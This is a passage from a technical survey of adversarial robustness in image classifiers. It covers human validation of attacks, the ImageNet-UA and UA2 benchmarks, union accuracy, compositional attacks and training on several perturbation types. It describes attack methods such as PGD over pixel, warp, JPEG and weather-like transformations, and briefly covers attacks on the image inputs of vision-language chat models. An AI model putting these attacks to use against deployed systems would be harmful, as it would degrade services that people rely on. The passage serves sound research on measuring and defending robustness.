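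The winning entry searched ordinary $L_\infty$ balls, raising the pixel limit from 4 levels to as many as 64 until it fooled a separate group of classifiers. Fazlija and colleagues later tested a related attack by the winning team, with no pixel limit. It fooled their robust classifier on only 3.6% of pictures. People gave those pictures a mean rating of −0.52, compared with 0.49 for real photographs, so the attack also failed the equivalence test.

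### Label changes inside the norm ball

A norm bound doesn't guarantee that the label survives either. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, looked for the opposite of the usual failure: a small change that gives the picture a new correct label while the classifier keeps the old one. They call the result an invariance adversarial example. With $O(x)$ for the label that people give, it satisfies

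$$f(x') = f(x), \qquad O(x') \ne O(x), \qquad \|x' - x\| \le \varepsilon,$$

and people must also recognise it as belonging to some class.

To turn an MNIST 8 into another digit, their program takes training images of the other digits, rotates and shifts them slightly to line them up with the 8, and chooses the closest. For the $L_0$ version, it splits the differing pixels into clusters and copies only as many clusters as it needs. The search doesn't use the classifier. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the limit.

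Forty people then labelled the altered digits, which were mixed with an equal number of ordinary ones. An attack counted as successful if at least 70% of the people who saw the digit agreed on the same new label. With changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, the usual limit for MNIST, the program succeeded on 21% of digits and the hand edits on 26%. With changes of up to 0.4, the program succeeded on 37% and the hand edits on 88%. The $L_0$ version succeeded on 55% and changed about 26 pixels on average.

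The results at 0.4 undermine one published network's certificate, a proof that it would keep at least 87% accuracy under any change of up to 0.4. On the 100 digits that the program altered, the network's output matched the original labels 96% of the time but people's labels only 63% of the time. On the hand-edited digits, it matched people's labels 12% of the time. The proof is correct, but it guarantees that the network's label will stay the same even when the right answer changes.

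Goodfellow's figures for MNIST point to the same problem. An image halfway between the two closest images of different digits is only 0.38 from each in $L_\infty$. With a budget of 0.4, it lies inside both balls, so a classifier robust around both digits would have to give it two labels.

Choosing a better distance does not solve the problem. Tramèr and colleagues proved that building one that always puts pictures with the same label closer together than pictures with different labels is as hard as building a perfect classifier. Anyone who had such a distance could label a new picture by finding the nearest labelled one.

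MNIST's budgets are large, but Bartoldson and colleagues found the same problem at the standard CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255, this time among ordinary attack successes. Their best network had 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack, which left 2,629 successful attacks on the 10,000 test pictures. Three members of the team and GPT-4 chose one of the ten classes for each attacked picture and marked their confidence as high or low. The three people later labelled the unaltered versions, and their accuracy was on average 25 percentage points lower on the attacked pictures than on the unaltered ones.

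Bartoldson and colleagues counted a picture as valid if two of the four people labelled it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. Of the 2,629 pictures that fooled the network, 727 were invalid and about 72% were valid. Removing the invalid pictures from the test raises the network's accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%. Their estimate that a tenth of attacked pictures no longer fit their labels is based instead on the average human error, which is 9.5% if people would have correctly labelled every picture that the network did. The 727 invalid pictures are 7.3% of the test set.

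That assumption may not hold, because nobody looked at the 7,371 pictures on which AutoAttack failed. Some of them could be invariance examples, where the correct label changed but the network's prediction did not. A tester can check for this by showing people a sample of the attack's failures along with its successes.

### When people disagree

About 39% of Bartoldson and colleagues' invalid pictures were "deceptive", meaning that most of the people saw the same wrong class as the network. For example, an attacked picture of a horse might look clearly like a dog, so the correct label has changed and the network's answer matches it. The other pictures were "ambiguous" and showed no clear object. They may have no correct label, so a test that forces people to choose a class will count their guesses as votes.

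The rule for combining votes also affects which images get a label. An earlier paper on these attacks, *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019), accepted whichever label got the most votes. So did *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* (2023), in which ten people labelled 500 altered digits. Under that rule, a digit can count as a 5 with four votes out of ten, whereas Tramèr and colleagues' 70% threshold would leave it without a label. The bird-or-bicycle judges had to be unanimous, which removes nearly all doubtful pictures but also lets one careless judge reject a good picture.

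Suppose 60% of all people would give an altered picture its original label. If five of them vote, there is a 68% chance that at least three will choose that label, which is enough for a majority, but only a 34% chance that at least four will, which a 70% threshold would require. Asking more people would give a more precise estimate of the 60%, but the picture would still be ambiguous.

People can also disagree because they are careless or because the classes are hard to tell apart, and showing them unaltered pictures helps to separate these causes. In Tramèr and colleagues' study, everyone gave the same label to 98 of the 100 unaltered digits, so the disagreements over altered digits came almost entirely from the alterations. If people also disagree about the unaltered pictures, the tester needs clearer classes or better instructions. Attention checks should have obvious answers, as SCOOTER's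 do. Excluding people because they disagree with the expected label would remove the evidence that the label has changed.

The safest approach is to offer people a "can't tell" option, count the pictures without an agreed label separately, and report the success rate with those pictures counted as valid and as invalid. If people keep the original label for 58 of the 100 successes in the example, give a new one to 30 and can't agree on 12, the valid success rate is 58% if the 12 don't count as valid and 70% if they do.

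## Scoring a classifier across many kinds of attack

Suppose a tester runs three attacks on a classifier, discards the pictures whose correct label changed, and measures robust accuracies of 5%, 30% and 50%. A second classifier scores 25% under each attack. The first has the higher average (28.3%) and the second has the higher minimum, so which one looks more robust depends on the summary used.

The best-known scoring scheme is ImageNet-UA, a benchmark by Kang and colleagues for unforeseen attacks, meaning those the defender did not use in training. They released it in 2019 and rebuilt it in 2023 with different attacks and a different scoring formula.

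### The 2019 score

The first version has six attacks. One changes pixels under an $L_1$ budget, which limits the sum of all the changes. Another, Elastic, applies a smoothed warp. The other four, JPEG, Fog, Snow and Gabor, are new. Fog takes an algorithm that graphics programs use to draw random clouds and lets the attacker choose its parameters. Defenders may train on $L_\infty$ or $L_2$ changes but not on any of the six attacks.

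The strengths of these attacks have no common unit. Fog's run from 128 to 8,192 and JPEG's from 0.062 to 2. Kang and colleagues therefore compare each classifier with a specialist. For attack $A$ at strength $\varepsilon$, they train networks on that same attack at a range of strengths and record the best accuracy that any of them reaches, which they call the adversarial training accuracy (ATA). The score for one attack uses six strengths:

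$$\mathrm{UAR}(A) = 100 \times \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6} \mathrm{Acc}(A, \varepsilon_k)}{\sum_{k=1}^{6} \mathrm{ATA}(A, \varepsilon_k)}.$$

A score of 100 means the classifier does as well as the specialists. The overall score, mUAR, is the mean of the scores for the six attacks. The ATA values are published, so a tester doesn't have to train any specialists.

The division matters because the six ATA values add up to 449.6 for Fog but 356.2 for JPEG. A classifier that averages 50% accuracy over the six strengths therefore scores 67 on Fog and 84 on JPEG. Adding up the accuracies before dividing also keeps the score stable. At the highest JPEG strength, even the specialists reach only 1.1% accuracy. Raising a classifier's accuracy there from 1.1% to 2.2% adds only 0.3 points to its JPEG score, but would add about 17 if the formula averaged six separate ratios.

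Kang and colleagues tested networks on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, with 200-step targeted attacks. The table gives $L_\infty$ and $L_2$ budgets on the 0-to-255 pixel scale, so an $L_2$ budget of 2,400 is about 9.4 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Training | Unaltered accuracy (%) | Score on $L_\infty$ | mUAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7 | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| $L_\infty$, budget 4 | 83.9 | 72.1 | 42.3 |
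| $L_\infty$, budget 32 | 70.8 | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| $L_2$, budget 2,400 | 76.8 | 79.6 | 50.7 |
| $L_2$, budget 4,800 | 68.3 | 80.4 | 50.5 |
| $L_\infty$ 16 and $L_2$ 4,800 together | 68.4 | 81.5 | 50.9 |

Raising the $L_\infty$ training budget from 4 to 32 improved the score on $L_\infty$ attacks by 16 points but cut the mean score on the other attacks from 42.3 to 31.8. Someone who ran only the usual norm-ball test would have picked the network that did worse on the other attacks. The larger budget also lowered ordinary accuracy by 13 points, but that can't fully explain the drop in the mean score, because the network with the largest $L_2$ budget lost even more ordinary accuracy and still scored 50.5. Kang and colleagues conclude that heavy $L_\infty$ training fits the network to that one kind of change and makes it less robust to others. Training on both norms together took twice the computation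 of $L_2$ training and raised the score by 0.2 points.

### Attacks that run PGD on something other than pixels

For the 2023 version, Kang and colleagues wrote nineteen attacks. Each runs PGD on the settings $\delta$ of a differentiable transformation, with a budget $\|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon$ where $p$ is 2 or infinity. They call these settings latent variables, but the settings belong to a drawing procedure (such as the brightness of a snowflake), not to a generative model. The perturbation set therefore has an exact boundary, unlike the sets in attacks that search a generator.

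Eight of the nineteen count towards the score, and the other eleven are there for tuning defences and for fuller tests. Besides Elastic, the eight are:

- **Wood** overlays rings like those in a sawn plank. The rings come from the formula $\sin\sqrt{u^2+v^2}$, which depends only on the distance from a centre, and the attacker shifts the coordinates $u$ and $v$ that go into it.
- **Glitch** greys out the picture, cuts it into horizontal bars and slides the colour channels within each bar independently, like a damaged video signal.
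- **JPEG** works on the numbers that a JPEG file stores. The format describes each small block of pixels as a sum of wave patterns, and the attacker changes the amounts of those patterns before the software turns them back into pixels.
- **Gabor** covers the picture with patches of fine stripes. The software stamps the stripes wherever a mostly empty grid has a non-zero entry, and the attacker sets those entries.
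- **Snow** builds flakes in a similar way, by passing a filter over a mostly empty grid, and the attacker sets the brightness of each flake.
- **Pixel** divides the picture into square blocks and fades each one towards its average colour. The attacker decides how far each block fades.
- **Kaleidoscope** scatters coloured polygons over the picture. The attacker chooses the colour inside each polygon and how light or dark its border pixels are.

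Each attack takes 80 to 100 steps on ImageNet. Gradient search works well for these attacks, unlike for rotations. When Kang and colleagues replaced it with a random search of 1,000 tries per picture, the classifier's accuracy was 74.1%, compared with 7.2% under gradient search.

The new score, UA2 (unforeseen adversarial accuracy), drops the comparison with specialists. It is the plain average of the eight robust accuracies, each at one fixed strength:

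$$\mathrm{UA2} = \frac{1}{8}\sum_{A} \mathrm{Acc}(A, \varepsilon_A).$$

The score has low, medium and high versions, and it uses medium attack strengths when no version is named. In the human study, people still labelled about 91% of the attacked pictures correctly, but they chose from a short list of labels drawn from 200 ImageNet classes. The classifiers have to choose among all 1,000, so the 91% isn't quite comparable with their scores, though it does show that most of the errors below are real.

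### What the eight accuracies add up to

The table gives the accuracy of six networks as percentages. DINOv2 is a large transformer trained on a very large set of unlabelled images. ConvNeXt-V2-large is a modern convolutional network, and ViT-base is a mid-sized transformer.

| | ResNet-50 | ResNet-50, $L_\infty$ (8/255) | ResNet-50, $L_2$ (5) | ViT-base, $L_\infty$ (4/255) | ConvNeXt-V2-large | DINOv2 |
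|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 76.1 | 54.5 | 56.1 | 76.8 | 87.3 | 86.1 |
| $L_\infty$, 4/255 | 0.0 | 38.9 | 34.1 | 57.1 | 0.0 | 15.3 |
| JPEG | 0.0 | 6.9 | 39.7 | 52.6 | 0.0 | 14.3 |
| Elastic | 4.4 | 11.8 | 11.9 | 26.3 | 39.1 | 42.6 |
| Wood | 6.3 | 23.9 | 19.4 | 47.2 | 34.4 | 39.7 |
| Glitch | 0.4 | 14.4 | 12.2 | 13.8 | 21.4 | 17.7 |
| Kaleidoscope | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 8.1 | 16.1 | 46.2 |
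| Pixel | 0.3 | 5.2 | 9.7 | 11.9 | 15.5 | 17.2 |
| Snow | 0.1 | 15.6 | 15.4 | 27.1 | 4.0 | 14.2 |
| Gabor | 0.9 | 1.2 | 2.5 | 19.5 | 23.1 | 29.9 |
| **UA2** | 1.6 | 10.0 | 13.9 | 25.8 | 19.2 | 27.7 |

DINOv2's accuracy ranged from 14.2% on Snow to 46.2% on Kaleidoscope. Its average across the eight attacks was 27.7%, the best score in the benchmark.

ConvNeXt-V2-large is the most surprising entry. Pixel changes of 4/255 fool it on every picture, yet it scores 19.2% on UA2, nearly twice as much as the $L_\infty$-trained ResNet-50. A classifier can evidently do fairly well on UA2 without norm robustness. The two networks also differ in size, design and training data, so comparing them doesn't show whether norm training helps, but closer pairs show a clear benefit. $L_\infty$ training raised a ResNet-50 from 1.6% to 10.0%. An ordinary ConvNeXt with 89 million parameters scored 9.7%, while an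 $L_\infty$-trained network of about that size and design scored 22.3%.

Size and pretraining help too. ConvNeXt-V2 networks with 29, 89 and 198 million parameters scored 9.8%, 14.9% and 19.1%. The older ConvNeXt-V1 design, which lacks V2's self-supervised pretraining and new normalisation layer, scored 5.1%, 9.7% and 10.6% at about the same sizes. More data alone helped less than AugMix, which mixes randomly altered copies of each training picture. Training on roughly a billion extra pictures raised one large network's mUAR from 13.4 to 19.0 in 2019, while AugMix raised a ResNet-50's from 13.2 to 23.2.

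The rows also show that the two routes protect against different attacks. Norm training helps most against JPEG and Snow, and hardly at all against Kaleidoscope. The big pretrained networks do best against Kaleidoscope, Elastic and Gabor. Averaging the rows hides this pattern, even though someone who runs an outdoor camera might care about Snow and not at all about Kaleidoscope.

### Was DINOv2 really that robust?

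DINOv2's accuracy under PGD barely fell as the budget grew, which is one of the usual signs of a failed search. It was 16.7% at a budget of 2/255, 15.3% at 4/255 and 14.4% at 8/255, while the accuracy of the $L_\infty$-trained ResNet-50 fell from 46.8% to 23.9% over the same range. When Kang and colleagues attacked DINOv2 with two stronger searches from AutoAttack, its accuracy was 0.0% at every budget. The ResNet-50's accuracy at 4/255 was only about five points lower under these searches than under PGD.

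The eight UA2 attacks use the same plain PGD that had failed on pixels, so DINOv2's 27.7% is probably too high. Its JPEG accuracy of 14.3% is the most doubtful figure, because it is close to the false 15.3% from the pixel attack, while the other large networks without adversarial training have zero on both. If a better search reduced the JPEG accuracy to zero, DINOv2's score would fall to 25.9%, just above the $L_\infty$-trained ViT-base. ConvNeXt-V2-large is better evidence that a network can score well on UA2 without norm robustness, because plain PGD already reduces its $L_\infty$ accuracy to zero and so shows no sign of failing on it.

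UA2 also assumes a white-box attacker. ConvNeXt-V2-tiny scored 12.2% when attacked directly, but 67.7% on images made to attack a ResNet-50. It scored 74.7% under random, unoptimised versions of the same changes, so the transferred attacks lowered its score by only about seven points more than random changes did.

### An average can hide a total failure

If a classifier has 50% accuracy against each of two attacks, the average is 50%. But an attacker who can try both on every picture may do far better. If the same half of the pictures survive both attacks, this attacker still fails on 50%. If the halves are opposite, every picture falls to one attack or the other, and the true robust accuracy is zero. In general, for accuracies $a_1$ and $a_2$,

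$$\max(0,\; a_1 + a_2 - 1) \;\le\; a_{\text{both}} \;\le\; \min(a_1, a_2).$$

Researchers call $a_{\text{both}}$ the union accuracy, meaning the share of pictures the classifier gets right under every attack. As *S2O* (2026) notes, it can't exceed the lowest single accuracy. DINOv2's union accuracy over the eight attacks is therefore between 0% and 14.2%, a range that can't be narrowed using the published averages.

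Results on CIFAR-10 suggest that union accuracy falls toward the low end of its possible range. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* reports average and union accuracy for twelve attacks: the eight from UA2, two pixel norms, stAdv and ReColorAdv. A network trained on $L_2$ changes had an average accuracy of 44.25% and a union accuracy of 0.10%. A network trained on $L_\infty$ changes had an average of 48.66% and a union accuracy of 1.31%. Its lowest accuracy on a single attack was 6.34%, against stAdv, so most of the pictures it classified correctly under stAdv were misclassified under at least one other attack.

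The right summary depends on the attacker. The average measures accuracy against someone who picks one attack at random and sticks with it. No attacker in Gilmer and colleagues' scenarios does this. The pirate and the spammer will try every attack they have, so union accuracy is the relevant measure for them. The average is still useful for tracking progress, because a union accuracy of 0.10% can't show whether a new training method has helped against eleven out of twelve attacks.

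### Choosing the attacks and their strengths

Union accuracy still depends on the tester's judgement. Adding an attack can only lower it, and one excessively strong attack can bring it to zero for every classifier. An average can give too much weight to a few closely related attacks, or one odd result can decide a comparison.

Kang and colleagues recommend $L_2$ training over $L_\infty$ training partly because it scored 13.9% against 10.0% in the UA2 table. The whole advantage comes from JPEG, where the $L_2$-trained network leads by 33 points. Over the other seven attacks, $L_2$ averages 10.2% and $L_\infty$ 10.4%. The JPEG attack is fairly similar to an $L_2$-ball attack, because the wave patterns in a JPEG block are a rotated set of axes for the pixel values, and rotating axes doesn't change Euclidean length. The $L_\infty$-trained ResNet-50's 6.9% on JPEG is also strangely low, given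 that two other $L_\infty$-trained networks kept 39.0% and 52.6%. The 2019 results support $L_2$ training better, since there it also brought large gains against Elastic, Snow and Gabor.

Leaving out JPEG also changes other comparisons. ConvNeXt-V2-large trails the $L_\infty$-trained ViT-base by 6.6 points on the full score but by only about 0.04 without JPEG.

Even two attacks of the same type can give very different results. Elastic and stAdv both warp the image, but the $L_\infty$-trained CIFAR-10 network with a union accuracy of 1.31% kept 51.00% accuracy under Elastic and 6.34% under stAdv. UA2 includes Elastic, so this network looks moderately resistant to warping. It would have shown almost no resistance if the benchmark had used stAdv instead.

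Attack strengths are even harder to choose. In 2019, Kang and colleagues set each attack's maximum strength at the point where a specialist's accuracy fell below 25% or the pictures began to confuse people. They then chose the six strengths whose ATA values best matched those for $L_\infty$ attacks. This didn't make the attacks equally hard. At the highest strength, specialists kept 64.7% accuracy on Fog and 1.1% on JPEG. In 2023, people failed on about a fifth of the medium-strength Glitch pictures, so a perfect score on that attack was unattainable.

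### MultiRobustBench

*MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) tests each of nine attack types at twenty strengths, 180 settings in all, so that the results depend less on any one strength. The types are three pixel-norm attacks, stAdv, ReColorAdv, Elastic, two JPEG attacks and two attacks limited by LPIPS. For each picture, a binary search finds the smallest strength that causes an error, which gives the accuracy at all twenty strengths without running every one.

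Like the 2019 score, theirs compares each classifier with specialists, in this case ResNet-18 networks that they trained on each attack. They divide first and summarise afterwards:

$$\mathrm{CR}_{\text{avg}} = 100 \times \operatorname{mean}_P \frac{\mathrm{acc}(P)}{\mathrm{acc}^*(P)}, \qquad \mathrm{CR}_{\text{worst}} = 100 \times \min_P \frac{\mathrm{acc}(P)}{\mathrm{acc}^*(P)}.$$

Here $P$ runs over all the settings and $\mathrm{acc}^*$ is the specialists' accuracy. Dividing by $\mathrm{acc}^*$ avoids penalizing a classifier for failing against an attack that no classifier can withstand. The worst-case score assumes an attacker who chooses one setting for the whole test set. Union accuracy, which lets the attacker choose a setting for each image, would be lower.

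Of 16 CIFAR-10 defences, the best average score was 67.76 and the best worst-case score was 3.30. Since $\mathrm{acc}^*$ can't exceed 100%, a score of 3.30 means an accuracy of at most 3.3% under some setting, while random guessing among ten classes would get 10%. The three defences with the best worst-case scores ranked fourth to sixth by average score and had the lowest accuracy on unaltered pictures.

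Warps were the hardest attacks to resist. No defence averaged more than 38.48 on Elastic or 50.35 on stAdv. In further tests of one type of adversarial training, adding a million synthetic pictures raised the average score but left the worst case about the same. Training for longer raised the average but lowered the worst case, because resistance to Elastic declined while resistance to everything else improved. Larger networks generally did worse than small ones, which seems to contradict the ConvNeXt results. This may be because these networks learned from CIFAR-10 alone, and Dai and colleagues suggest that the larger ones overfit the attack used in training.

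### Several changes to one picture

A union test still applies only one kind of change to a picture at a time. A real attacker can tilt a picture, warm its colours and add noise at once, as Laidlaw and Feizi's combined attack did. In *Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness*, Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues (2022) chain up to six changes: hue, saturation, rotation, brightness, contrast and $L_\infty$ noise. Each change acts on the output of the one before, and PGD tunes each change's setting within its own range.

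The order in which the changes are applied affects the resulting image. For a pixel value of 0.6, adding 0.2 for brightness and then multiplying by 1.2 for contrast gives 0.96, while the reverse order gives 0.92. Six changes have 720 possible orders, too many to try on every picture, so Hsiung and colleagues use gradients to choose one. They keep a table in which $z_{ij}$ is the weight of change $j$ at position $i$. At each position, the program blends the results of all six changes according to these weights, which makes the loss differentiable with respect to the order. After each gradient step it rescales the rows and columns to sum to 1, and finally it converts the weights into a definite order. Against an $L_\infty$-trained CIFAR-10 network, the full attack reduced accuracy to 10.8% with a random order and 3.7% with the learned one.

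The next table shows percentage accuracy on ImageNet as the chain gets longer.

| Changes | Ordinary ResNet-50 | $L_\infty$-trained ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.1 | 62.4 |
| Hue | 50.9 | 38.1 |
| Hue, saturation | 45.8 | 33.9 |
| Hue, saturation, rotation, brightness | 25.8 | 14.4 |
| All but $L_\infty$ noise | 21.1 | 9.0 |
| All six | 0.0 | 2.8 |

In every row before noise is added, the $L_\infty$-trained network is less accurate than the ordinary network. Its lower starting accuracy isn't the only reason, because with all five semantic changes it kept 14% of its original accuracy, while the ordinary network kept 28%.

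Hsiung and colleagues also argue that norm-ball rankings are misleading, because their ranking of ten leading CIFAR-10 models had a correlation of only 0.36 to 0.38 with AutoAttack's. This evidence is weak because, with ten models, a rank correlation must reach about 0.65 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, and they report a correlation of just 0.16 between the random-order and learned-order versions of their own attack. Dai and colleagues object that uniform changes of hue or brightness are much weaker than stAdv or ReColorAdv, so surviving them is weaker evidence of robustness. Chains of changes also need a separate human check, since five changes that are each harmless may together make a picture unrecognizable.

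A combined attack can be strong even when the attacker optimises only part of it. *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026) adds ordinary random noise to images that already contain an adversarial patch. A ResNet-18's accuracy fell to between 1.64% and 3.40%, depending on the type of noise. The attack's success rate against SqueezeNet, a very small network, rose from 58% to over 75%.

### Current models

Most recent results for newer classifiers come from pixel attacks or fixed sets of difficult images, so they can't be compared with the UA2 figures.

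Specialised training has improved accuracy under pixel attacks, but ordinary training has not. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) lists ImageNet classifiers from *RobustBench* that keep up to 53.6% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255. For the eleven with the lowest accuracy under 100 steps of PGD, AutoAttack lowered accuracy by a further 2.3 to 6.0 points, far less than DINOv2's fall to zero. On ImageNet-100, *Robust CurveMoE* (2026) reports a union accuracy of 39.65% over $L_1$, $L_2$ and $L_\infty$ attacks, but its training was designed for those three norms, so none of the attacks was unforeseen.

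CLIP, a widely used network that matches pictures with captions, has almost no norm robustness without a defence. In *Enhancing CLIP Robustness via Cross-Modality Alignment* (2025), PGD reduced CLIP's ImageNet accuracy from 62.1% to 1.1%. With the paper's defence, accuracy was 50.0% under PGD and 42.3% under the Carlini–Wagner attack, so the score depends on the attack used, even within one norm ball.

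Chat models that accept pictures use networks like CLIP to process them. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) ran PGD on the image input of LLaVA-1.5 and Llama 3.2 Vision at several budgets and found that the two models lose accuracy in different patterns. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a model with several vision networks is only as robust as the weakest of them, much as union accuracy is limited by the worst attack.

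For semantic changes, *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) compares four vision-language models, including two versions of CLIP, on existing difficult pictures, without searching for changes that fool each model. A version of CLIP designed for robustness did worse than plain CLIP on ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong, and on photographs containing misleading written words. SigLIP2, a newer model of the same general type, did better than both in nearly all the tests.

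DINOv2's successor also looks stronger on tests like these. *DINOv3* (2025) reports gains of 13 points on photographs of objects in unusual positions and 10 points on drawings and other renditions, along with the best resistance to random corruptions among comparable models. But accuracy under random corruptions is a poor predictor of accuracy under attack. When Kang and colleagues applied their eight changes at random, an ordinary ResNet-50 scored 55.2% and an $L_2$-trained one 43.2%. When PGD chose the settings, the $L_2$-trained network did better, scoring 13.9% against 1.6% for the ordinary one.

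## Training and certifying classifiers against these attacks

Training a classifier on one attack often protects it against that attack only. When Laidlaw and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on stAdv images, its accuracy under stAdv rose from 0% to 53.9%, but was only 5.1% under ReColorAdv and 0.1% under pixel changes of 8/255. For more protection, a defender can train on several attacks or on one broader set of changes, clean each image before classifying it, or try to prove that no attack of a given kind can succeed.

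### Training on several attacks at once

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, compare two ways of combining attacks. With perturbation sets $S_1, \dots, S_n$, the network can minimise the average of the worst-case losses or only the largest of them:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{x' \in S_i(x)} L(\theta, x', y) \qquad \text{or} \qquad \max_i \; \max_{x' \in S_i(x)} L(\theta, x', y).$$

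The worst-case version on the right matches union accuracy, because it trains on whichever attack does the most damage to each picture. Both versions run every attack on every training picture, so computation grows in proportion to the number of attacks. Picking one attack at random for each batch avoids this growth.

How training combines the attacks can matter a lot. In Laidlaw and colleagues' tests with four attacks on CIFAR-10, union accuracy was 0.7% when training picked attacks at random, 14.7% when it used the average loss and 21.4% when it used the worst-case loss. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* used the same four kinds of attack with half the $L_2$ budget. In its tests, random picking reached 30.8%, slightly better than training on the average loss, and took a quarter of the time. Training on the worst-case loss was still the best, at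 37.4%.

A network trained on several attacks usually does worse on each than a specialist, meaning a network trained on that attack alone. The table gives the accuracies Tramèr and Boneh reported, in per cent. "Ceiling" is the weaker specialist's accuracy on its own attack, the most a combined network could reach if it matched both specialists.

| Pictures | Attacks | Ceiling | Union accuracy | Blended attack |
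|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | $L_\infty$, rotations and shifts | 91.4 | 83.8 | 62.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | $L_\infty$ (4/255), rotations and shifts | 71.0 | 65.7 | 56.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | $L_\infty$ (4/255) and $L_1$ | 66.2 | 61.1 | 58.0 |

The blended attack splits one budget between two kinds of change. For example, it might rotate a picture by up to 15 degrees instead of 30 and then add pixel noise at half strength. Blending two pixel norms gains little. For a linear classifier it gains nothing, because the margin falls by a weighted average of the two separate drops, which can't exceed the larger one. This argument fails for rotations because they don't simply add to the pixel values, and blending them with pixel noise does much more damage.

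Tramèr and Boneh also trained an MNIST network on $L_1$, $L_2$ and $L_\infty$ attacks together. It looked fairly robust under gradient attacks, but its union accuracy was only about 50% once they added attacks that don't use gradients. The first layer had learned to ignore any pixel below a threshold. Most MNIST pixels are black, and a small $L_\infty$ change never raises them above it. An $L_2$ attacker can raise a few pixels above the threshold, but the gradient at a black pixel is zero, so gradient attacks miss these changes. Training against PGD had produced gradient masking, which means that a trained defence needs testing with attacks that weren't used in training.

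### A task where no classifier can resist both attacks

Training may not be the only cause of the gap. Tramèr and Boneh analyse a task with two classes, $y = +1$ and $y = -1$. Each input has one strong feature $x_0$, which usually equals $y$, and $d$ weak features, each equal to $y\eta$ plus random noise with standard deviation 1.

With $d = 10{,}000$ and $\eta = 0.03$, a single weak feature is almost useless for predicting the label. But the sum of the weak features averages $+300$ or $-300$, depending on the label, with a standard deviation of 100, so its sign is right about 99.9% of the time. An $L_\infty$ attacker with a budget of $2\eta = 0.06$ can shift every weak feature and move that average from $+300$ to $-300$ while barely changing $x_0$. An $L_1$ attacker with a budget of 2 can change $x_0$ from $+1$ to $-1$ but can move the sum by at most 2.

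Using both kinds of feature doesn't help. An input of class $+1$ after the $L_\infty$ attack has the same distribution as an input of class $-1$ after the $L_1$ attack. In both cases $x_0$ is usually $+1$ and the weak features are centred on $-0.03$. Any increase in a classifier's accuracy on one of these inputs therefore lowers its accuracy on the other by the same amount, and its average error over the two attacks is at least 50%.

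They prove a similar but slightly weaker result for $L_\infty$ changes and small shifts, which can hide the strong feature among the weak ones. They stress that real photographs are far more complicated than this. The example shows that a conflict can exist, but it doesn't measure how severe the conflict is for photographs of cats and lorries.

### Pixel changes and warps together

Pixel changes and small warps seem to conflict much less. Zhang and Wang train on pictures that contain both, $x' = A(x, w) + \delta$, where $w$ is a flow field capped at 0.3 pixels and $\delta$ is pixel noise of up to 8/255. At each step the attack updates the flow, warps the original again, and only then computes the gradient for the noise. Training this way gave 64.0% accuracy under PGD, compared with 32.6% when they took both gradients from a single pass.

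The table gives percentage accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attacks of 20 steps. "One step" and "several steps" refer to the attack used in training.

| Training | Unaltered | Pixels | Warps | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels, several steps | 85.7 | 44.9 | 45.6 | 11.6 |
| Warps, several steps | 91.0 | 18.7 | 70.8 | 13.4 |
| Both, several steps | 76.4 | 50.4 | 60.2 | 29.6 |
| Pixels, one step | 91.1 | 58.4 | 53.7 | 35.8 |
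| Both, one step | 92.1 | 64.0 | 68.0 | 53.1 |

The 20-step attack overstates the robustness of the network in the last row, whose pixel accuracy fell from 64.0% to 52.7% when the attack ran for 100 steps. The 68.0% for warps also comes from a 20-step search and may be too high. A network trained with budgets of only 2/255 and 0.1 pixels kept 67.5% accuracy under the 100-step attack at 8/255, far more than the network trained at that strength. Training on weaker attacks should not normally give better protection against strong ones, so gradient masking may explain this result. The several-step rows are probably more reliable evidence, and they show a real gain against the combined attack, though accuracy on unaltered pictures drops by about nine points.

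Sun and colleagues' attack includes rotations and shifts, which conflict with pixel robustness. It combines a flow field with a general linear transformation whose six parameters cover rotation, shifting and scaling. In their plots, the loss surface is much smoother than the one Engstrom and colleagues found for rotations and shifts alone, which had many peaks. This suggests that gradient steps may work better for the combined attack, though a plot shows only a thin slice of a space with thousands of dimensions.

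To balance the goals, they look for a Pareto front, the set of networks that can't improve on one score without losing on another. The three several-step networks in the table have this relationship to each other, since none beats another in every column. Their method uses an outer optimisation to train the network and an inner one to balance the losses, accounting for how the losses vary together. They report better trade-offs than with earlier strategies. Someone still has to choose a point on the front, and the choice depends on which attacker the classifier will face.

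### Training within a perceptual distance

Any list of attacks will be incomplete. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore train on a single set meant to contain every change that people would overlook, and they measure changes with LPIPS. Both pictures go through a neural network. At each position in each layer, the network produces a list of numbers, one per channel, which the software scales to length 1. It then divides each layer by the square root of its number of positions and joins everything into one long vector $\phi(x)$. The distance is

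$$d(x, x') = \|\phi(x) - \phi(x')\|_2.$$

Suppose a layer has two channels. Normalization turns both (3, 4) and (6, 8) into (0.6, 0.8), so doubling the strength of a response doesn't count as a change. It turns (4, 3) into (0.8, 0.6). If every position in the layer changes from (3, 4) to (4, 3) and no other layer changes, the distance is 0.28.

Because projecting onto an LPIPS limit is difficult, their strongest attack, the Lagrangian Perceptual Attack (LPA), uses a penalty that applies only outside the limit:

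$$\max_{x'} \; \Big(\max_{i \ne y} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_y\Big) - \lambda \max\big(0,\; d(x, x') - \varepsilon\big).$$

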